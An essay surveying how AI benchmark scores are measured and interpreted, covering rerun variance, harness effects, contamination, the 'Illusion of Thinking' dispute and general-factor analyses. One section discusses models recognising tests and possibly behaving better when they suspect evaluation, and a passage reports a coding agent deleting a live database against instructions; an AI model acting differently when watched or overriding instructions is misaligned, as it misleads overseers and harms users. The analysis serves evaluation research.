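### Reruns, rewording and the harness

Even a large benchmark gives different scores when nothing about the test changes. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely word, didn't help. Small differences in how the hardware calculates can still change a word early on, and the agent then takes different steps.

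Scores typically varied by about 1.5 points around the average, so two single runs have to differ by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Papers often report improvements of two or three points. Scores on individual tasks vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 on an expenses task, but Qwen didn't repeat that score in other runs.

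Rewording a request can change the result more than rerunning it. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, and measured what share of its original accuracy each agent kept. On GAIA, this ranged from 66% to 100%. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept 77%, so its accuracy would fall from 68.5% to about 53%.

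However, not all the rewritten requests are equivalent. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Other versions may have lost information, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from GPT-4o's rewriting.

A model's score can also depend heavily on the harness. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and 34.9% with another called R2E-Gym. That gap is far larger than any difference between their reruns. For DeepSWE-preview, however, the averages with the two harnesses were only three points apart.

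Different versions of the same harness can also give different scores. Princeton audited its GAIA harness and found that a missing component made agents fail every task with an Excel file, while other gaps let them look up the answers. Rerunning a test doesn't reveal such faults, because they affect every run. Scores also vary because simulated customers make mistakes and human graders disagree.

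### An error bar for fifty tasks

A small test has another source of error, since a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a model that solves 40 of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, on each side of the 80% score, from roughly 69% to 91%.

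Suppose a second model solves 44 of the 50, or 88%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(5.7² + 4.6²), or 7.3 points, and the lead would be 8 points give or take 14. Because they took the same test, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which takes account of the correlation *r* between their results:

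standard error of the difference = √(5.7² + 4.6² − 2*r* × 5.7 × 4.6)

If *r* is 0.5, this comes to 5.2 points. The lead is now 8 points, give or take 10, so the test still doesn't show which model is better.

With so few tasks, it is safer to count the tasks that only one model solved. If the models are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. A 4–0 result in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight, and a 6–0 result one time in 32. To meet the usual 5% standard, a lead on 50 tasks therefore has to be at least six tasks, or 12 percentage points. It has to be larger if each model solves tasks that the other fails. For example, 10–4 is also a six-task lead, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time.

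Repeated attempts reduce only some of this error. On 50 tasks with one attempt each, both the steady and the erratic agent have a standard error of 6.1 points. Five attempts per task cut the erratic agent's error to 2.7 points, but the steady agent's stays at 6.1 because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. Treating the 250 attempts as separate tasks would give 2.7 points for both. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report. The paper also reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

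### Different toasts, all of them good

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a writing assistant would be terrible at its job if it produced the same story every time, and they suggest leaving out any metric that conflicts with an agent's purpose.

Distinguishing consistent quality from identical content resolves much of the conflict. Outcome consistency depends only on whether each attempt succeeds. An assistant that wrote five different good wedding toasts would score 1, as would one that wrote the same good toast five times. A measure of diversity would distinguish the two, and would also detect repetition by a model like GPT-5.4, which put "quasar" in 39 of 40 word lists.

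Metrics that reward taking the same steps in the same order do conflict with creative work, since a writer may need to try several approaches. Even consistent quality matters less when people ask for ten ideas and keep one. In that case pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is a suitable measure, provided that people can recognise the good idea and are willing to read all ten.

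### How much consistency a claim needs

How much consistency matters depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues think that when an agent acts alone and the stakes are high, consistency matters until accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They concede that this is a judgement and that agents might reach that accuracy sooner than they expect.

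Current benchmarks are far too small to show that an agent has reached this level. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts still has a 5% chance of succeeding 3,000 times in a row, so a claim of 99.9% reliability needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A claim of 99.999% needs about 300,000. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins and doing more runs where mistakes are more serious. Setting the minimums in advance stops a company from lowering them after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show what they should be.

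Evidence from deployment could help settle that. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given warning of several real incidents, such as a coding agent from Replit deleting a live database against instructions. But they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards, which is much easier than predicting incidents. A better test would take agents with similar average scores but different pass^k, give them the same job, and compare the cost of their failures per 1,000 tasks. If the costs were similar, the average score would be enough for that job. Pan and colleagues point out that organisations rarely record how many tasks their systems attempt, so even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate.

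The same records for human staff would show how much inconsistency employers already accept. Two airline employees may also decide the same refund request differently. An agent has to be more consistent than they are only if its mistakes are more serious or harder to catch.

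## Whether a score reflects the ability or the test

A test can give the same result every time and still mismeasure the ability. A student who has seen the answers passes on every attempt, and one who panics in exams may keep failing despite knowing the subject. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use two such students in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) to explain Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is how someone does on a particular occasion.

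People can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability, and psychologists allow for both. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers mostly doubt a model's successes but accept its failures as proof that it lacks the ability. Doubting successes is reasonable, since the test may have been in the model's training data. But failures can mislead too, because researchers have marked models down for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

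### Detecting contamination

The simplest check for contamination is to compare old questions with new ones of the same kind. For example, people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but language models did worse. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the models had seen some of the older questions in training. Such a comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee.

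Researchers can also alter old questions, as they did when they renamed the blocks in planning problems or made the popcorn bag transparent. Or they can hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 this way. All three filled in the hidden part correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a few correct guesses don't prove contamination. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) adds that an audit should count near-copies of a question together as one piece of evidence, or it will seem more sensitive than it is.

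Private test sets are meant to prevent contamination. ARC Prize, for instance, reports leading scores only on fully or partly private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). However, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that companies often can't share a model's weights with an outside tester. If the tester sends the questions to the company instead, the questions are no longer fully private. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one.

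OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested whether models had memorized material from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and exact fix when given only its identification number.

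The audit also found the opposite problem, tests that rejected correct fixes. Of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, at least 59.4% had faults, mostly of this kind. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. On those tasks, a model could fail despite writing a correct fix, and pass if it remembered the original one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

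### How much contamination can raise a score

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured contamination that ordinary filters miss, where training examples pose the same task as a test question in different words. They used a program to find the examples in Olmo 3's public training data that were closest in meaning to each question, then used Gemini models to check whether those examples were duplicates.

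Researchers found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

Learning from a duplicate of a test question can be legitimate. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a student who practised this in a programming course would have learned something useful. It matters more whether the gains carry over to other tests. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its score rose by about 20 percentage points on both the trained half and the unseen half, but did not rise on a separate benchmark of detective stories. When duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of the natural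 rate, the score on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

That figure shows what contamination can do, but it doesn't show how inflated any published score is. The researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR in the part of Olmo 3's data that they searched. The detective benchmark was also a weak control. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it, compared with 24% for guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

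### Models that recognise a test

A model sometimes recognises that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the question. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning on a task whose description omitted a parameter the grading program required. The model remembered the parameter from the software's release notes and added: "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Recognising a test can also lower a score, as when Claude mistook the altered story about the flower for a standard false-belief test.

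Recognising a test barely helps a model with a new planning problem, since it still has to find a plan. This recognition matters more in tests of conduct. An agent might refuse an improper refund because it suspects a trap, then grant one to a real customer. A role-playing agent might keep a secret because it expects to be graded on it. Simulations contain many clues that they are not real, such as unusually polite customers and an airline where the date never changes. High scores on tests of conduct are therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will treat real people.

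These examples show that recognition happens, but not how often. Reading a model's reasoning also misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Comparing how often an agent breaks rules in a test and in real use would give better evidence of whether recognition changes its behaviour.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the best-known claim that reasoning models fail at planning. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, and used a program to check every move.

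| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
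| Blocks World | Restack blocks in a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles got harder. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also reasoned for less time, although most were far below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

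*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Its most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms, but the Apple study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt at them as a failure. The Apple researchers later dropped those puzzles, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

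The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks but not 13. Eight disks require 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stopped before reaching the limit, quoting one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But the Apple researchers found that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40, whereas a model that had merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

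Lawsen also notes that even rare slips ruin a long answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If its success rate there was 95% and a slip was equally likely at every move, it should have solved eight disks, which take 255 moves, about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31)). It almost never did, so occasional slips don't explain the collapse either.

Several models solved Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. Success in a new answer format is good evidence of a hidden ability if the format removes an obstacle without supplying the solution. This program is a textbook exercise, so the models could have recalled it. The result shows that they knew the method, but the Apple study had shown that they couldn't reliably carry it out move by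 move.

In Blocks World, the instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, but the checker accepted any valid solution. The point of collapse also depended heavily on how much randomness the model used in choosing words. DeepSeek-R1 failed at four blocks when it always chose its most likely word, but not until 30 blocks with the usual randomness.

Later tests contradict the idea of a fundamental barrier at these sizes. In the comparison with classical planners, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the Blocksworld tasks without tools, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of more than 1,700 steps. The Apple study correctly reported that the reasoning models of early 2025 failed at some short, solvable puzzles, but it was wrong to treat those failures as evidence of a limit on the whole approach.

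### One model, 100% and 70.3%

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, raises the same question about the harness. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, so the choice of harness affects which model seems best.

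The table shows how much the harness can change an older model's score, with three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The first two are from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the third is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score (July 2026) |
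|---|---|
| Official: discards the model's reasoning after each action and drops the oldest messages | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's: keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories | 38.3% |
| Schema: has the model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them | 95.4% |

Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which makes their score somewhat too high. Schema also provides a strategy for working out the games, so its score reflects both the model and the harness.

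OpenAI's changes only restore the model's memory, so they are a fairer way to reveal an ability it already had. GPT-6 Astra's results in September support this. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. The low scores therefore seem to come mainly from the model losing track between moves, since it could work out nearly all the games when it kept its reasoning.

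ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. Deciding which notes to carry forward is also a useful ability. But using the same interface for every model isn't necessarily neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

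The 100% score is better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can explore an unfamiliar game, infer its rules and plan, because the model kept its memory between moves, as did the people who set the human baseline. The 70.3% score is the right figure for the claim that it can do so using only its own notes. Both scores also depend on how many actions a player needs compared with the human baseline, so neither is the percentage of games solved.

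### People under the same conditions

Test conditions other than memory can also differ between people and models. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question without any preparation. A model that has only learned to continue text may also fail a false-belief test because it can't answer in the required format. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether the model gives the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one.

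Researchers may also expect too much of models because they overestimate people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this "anthropofabulation", a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. The Apple study makes this mistake more likely because it didn't test people on its puzzles. Few people could write out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves without an error, and we wouldn't conclude from one wrong move that a person can't reason.

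Sceptics can reply that the distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability despite failing the test should therefore have evidence, such as the model succeeding once the supposed obstacle is removed. The same standard should apply to people, who can also make mistakes because they are bored or misread the instructions.

Many human baselines are too weak to support a comparison. Some leave out details such as time limits, as *HumanVQA* found for image benchmarks, and some rely on very few people. Only two people attempted the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%. For its successor, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task, and each task in the final set was solved by at least two of them. This shows that people can solve all the tasks, but a task that eight out of ten people failed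 would still qualify, so an average person's score can be far below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, would make such weaknesses visible. It asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why. These rules would suit tests of planning or social reasoning equally well.

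### Checks that both sides could accept

Sceptics and defenders could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on the test before anyone runs it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed recommendations from 52 studies, includes registering the protocol in advance among them. For a puzzle like Tower of Hanoi, the two sides could agree on the following:

- Testers confirm that every puzzle has a solution and that a full answer fits well within the output limit.
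- They change a rule so that the textbook method no longer works, and keep the new puzzles private until the test.
- The model answers both with a list of moves and with a program, and testers report the two scores separately.
- They run the model with a standard harness and with its developer's own, and publish both setups.
- A described group of people attempts the same puzzles with the same instructions, time limit and access to notes.

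Success on the new puzzles would be hard to attribute to recall. Failure in both formats and with both harnesses would be hard to attribute to the output limit or lost memory. If the model succeeded only with a program, both sides could accept that it had found a method but couldn't carry it out by hand.

Published results rarely contain enough detail to determine whether a score reflects the ability or the test. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined reported how hard testers had tried to get a model's best performance. That figure is approximate because independent coders often disagreed about how to apply the paper's categories.

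## Whether the scores support claims of broad capability

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of new planning puzzles under conditions that sceptics and defenders agreed on in advance. The narrowest claim this result could support is that the model does well on puzzles of this kind. Supporting this claim requires only a correct answer key and enough puzzles for a small margin of error.

To support the bolder claim that the model can plan, its scores must also agree with scores on other planning tests (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of unrelated things (discriminant validity). Kearns points out that if two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with history trivia, they are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical ability.

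The strongest claim is that the model is broadly capable, meaning it would do well on most mental tasks, including kinds nobody has tested. A list of successes can't establish this by itself, because the list may happen to include only tasks the model is good at. Supporters also need a reason to expect success to carry over to untested tasks, and their best one is that scores on very different tests are correlated.

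### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

Imagine that researchers give many models four tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. They rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, for a total of 4. They then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½, and the variance of the sum is:

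(½)² × (4 + 12 × 0.8) = 3.4

The 4 comes from the tests' own variances. The 12 counts each of the six pairs twice, as the algebra of a squared sum requires. Since 3.4 is 85% of 4, one factor carries 85% of the variance. Three further dimensions carry 5% each. (This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, and would give 80%.)

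If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k* of the total variance. A large general factor is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, and it adds no information about why the tests correlate.

### How strong the factor is in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people's.

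Some of the difference comes from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores more precise and so raises the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with three knowledge tests that correlated at 0.98 or more.

Later analyses with other models and tests also found a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90%, but across only 19 models and five benchmarks.

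An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and instead found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models, and all of those language models are now very old. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the one-factor and three-factor results partly to test batteries that leave out important aspects of ability.

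A general factor also describes differences between models, not how good any of them is. Ilić and Gignac point out that in people it appears at every level of ability. A group of weak models could have a very strong general factor if the same models did slightly better than the others on every test. If every model scored 100% on every test, there would be no general factor, because the scores would not vary. Evidence that a model is broadly capable has to include how well it scores, as well as whether scores on different tests are correlated across models.

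### Epoch AI's index and what it leaves out

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a rating. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2, a model rated 150 should score about 73% and a model rated 130 about 5%. A program fits all the ratings together, so Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

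The index is based on the finding that benchmarks mostly agree. On Epoch AI's page about benchmark correlations, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. The median was only about 0.1 higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, than for benchmarks in different categories. This supports the claim of broad capability but weakens claims about particular abilities. If a coding test agrees with a mathematics test almost as well as with another coding test, its score is little evidence of coding ability in particular.

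Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation left after the first factor, which explained about half the variance in that dataset. On a second, much weaker factor, models that did unusually well for their general level on agent tests, such as operating computers and simulated office work, tended to do relatively badly on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models at one end of this factor were all Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. All ten are now old, and the second factor was only borderline significant. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled gaps with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do.

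Krakauer also found that the correlations left after removing the first factor averaged −0.24, which he reads as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But a negative average is almost unavoidable, because removing the shared part of five similar tests leaves five remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so their correlations have to average about −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations that remained are better evidence of specialisation. One was between hard mathematics and advanced science (0.59), and the other was between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

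Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world. Epoch AI counts the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

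The difference matters most for untested tasks. In the deep world, a high rating is a good reason to expect success on a new kind of task, but in the contingent world this is true only if the developer has also trained for something similar.

### Size, date and ability

Critics suspect that the general factor in language models' scores reflects differences in the models' size and training, which vary much as age varies among children. In a group of children aged five to 12, scores in reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three, but this would not show that reading and throwing depend on one ability.

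Release date accounts for some of the correlation between benchmark scores. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each benchmark's scores, the first factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

Kearns tries to separate size from ability. He uses 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis treats scores as a mixture of hidden abilities and error. Kearns adds size as a cause of the abilities:

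ability = *w* × log(size) + whatever size doesn't explain

score = sum of (weight × ability) over all abilities + error peculiar to the test

Each ability has its own *w*, so model size can raise one ability more than another. He also rescales the scores, because models improve along an S-shaped curve as they grow. On the new scale, a rise from 90% to 95% on a two-option question counts twice as much as a rise from 75% to 80%.

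The ordinary analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's version gave three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that size only made it look as if there was a general factor.

His other results don't support this. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The rescaling therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size did very little. Separately, subtracting the effect of size from every task lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. The factors in his model can also correlate with each other, and a more general factor could still explain those correlations.

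Kearns tested whether the abilities he identified predicted scores on tasks he had held back. On average, they predicted these scores better than abilities from a standard method, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). He did show that the number of factors depends heavily on statistical choices, which is a good reason not to treat any published factor as a discovery about how models work.

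Size is also only one part of scale. A small model trained for a long time on good data can beat a larger one, and Kearns had no measure of training, so training differences may account for some of the remaining 0.48. Many of the 4,395 models are probably variants of the same few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

Even if model size and training fully explained the scores, part of the claim of broad capability would still hold. More training may give a model a general ability, just as schooling improves many of a child's abilities. Someone choosing between two models mainly wants to know which will do better at most things, and a general rating helps with that whatever its cause.

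### The museum of everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite benchmark can stand for general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. A benchmark is similarly incomplete because its makers have to choose particular tasks and data, and those choices reflect their own purposes and what was easy to collect. Adding more tasks would still leave most of the world out.

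Taken literally, this argument would rule out even a driving test, which is finite but gives useful evidence about roads that the learner hasn't driven on. A sample of tasks can represent a larger set if people have defined that set and sampled fairly from it. Makers of general benchmarks usually do neither, because nobody has a list of all mental tasks to draw from. Instead, they collect tasks that are available, easy to score and hard for current models. The argument is therefore strongest against calling such a collection "general", and much weaker against a benchmark with a defined scope, such as one that samples the work of named occupations.

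### The missing correlations between the four abilities

The factor analyses cover planning, social reasoning, creativity and tool use unevenly. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measures any of the four. Tool use is the best covered, because Epoch AI's data include several tests of agents, but those tests also require planning. Epoch AI lists the benchmarks with the most weight in its two factors, and none of them is mainly a test of theory of mind or creativity.

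The general pattern has exceptions. More capable models tend to give less varied answers to the same request, and GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on parts of SimpleToM. So a high general rating doesn't guarantee a high score on every measure of the four abilities, though the exceptions are too scattered to show how strongly the abilities are related.

To check whether the scores support claims of broad capability, researchers could give the same models at least two tests of each ability, in different formats. If the tests measure these abilities, scores on two planning tests should agree more closely than scores on a planning test and a creativity test that share only a multiple-choice format. The results from Desai and colleagues suggest that many current tests would fail this check.

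The study would also need many models. If 40 models took two tests and the scores correlated at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70, which includes both weak and strong correlations. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

### From "sparks" to "the evidence is clear"

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to Krakauer, the paper argued that GPT-4 could solve new problems in fields as different as mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Critics could draw on a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet. He held that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can increase a system's skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason.

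GPT-4 also did badly on PlanBench and FANToM. Its successes still count, but these failures show how much a claim of breadth can depend on who picks the examples.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that "by reasonable standards" machines already have general intelligence (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, explains that they don't expect an AI system to think the way people do, surpass them or master every task, since no person can do everything either. They look for increasingly demanding evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

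This is a sensible way to judge breadth, and it avoids holding machines to a standard that people would fail. However, the examples quoted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* don't all come from one model. They include GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and readers preferring AI-written literary texts to those of human experts. GPT-4.5 needed a carefully written persona to pass, and it wasn't one of the models that won gold. In the experiment on imitating famous authors, experts preferred AI prose only after the AI had been fine-tuned. Together, these results show that AI as a field has become broad, but to show that one model is broadly capable, the same model has to achieve all of them.

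Newer models strengthen the case that a single system can be broadly capable. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is especially relevant because the games are meant to be unfamiliar, although the model needed an adapted harness.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *A Definition of AGI* sets a standard that the models of 2025 did not meet, while Chen and colleagues set a lower one. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a model can seem to understand language without understanding it as people do. She may be right, but her objection is to a claim about how models work, and a model could be broadly capable while working very differently from a person.

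### Predictions made before the test

Broad capability implies success on tasks that nobody has tried yet, so the fairest test of the claim is to predict results on such tasks in advance. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. It also sees two obstacles. Outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training. And benchmarks that the best models fail get more attention, which makes models look less general than they are.

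Assessing claims of broad capability would need tests like EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July. It uses a complex board game to measure whether AI systems learn from experience, and the systems struggled. But one new test on which models do badly could be an example of the selection that Epoch AI warns about.

A fairer trial could work like this:

1. People who don't build models design 20 new kinds of task, and a lottery picks ten of them.
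2. Before any model attempts the ten, forecasters publish a predicted score for each model. One group uses only a general rating, another uses separate ability scores, and a third uses only size, developer and release date.
3. The organisers publish every result, including those on tasks that turn out to be easy.

If the general rating predicted the scores as well as the separate ability scores did, this would be strong evidence of a broad ability that carries over to new tasks. If the separate scores predicted them clearly better, knowing what a model is good at would matter more than knowing its overall level. If size, developer and date predicted them just as well as either, the test scores would add little. ADeLe has predicted success on benchmarks it wasn't trained on, but those benchmarks already existed. Ilić and Gignac cite a related proposal from the psychologist Douglas Detterman,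 who wanted experts on human intelligence to write a unique set of IQ tests for computers. In the harder version of his proposal, nobody could add data or methods to suit the tests.

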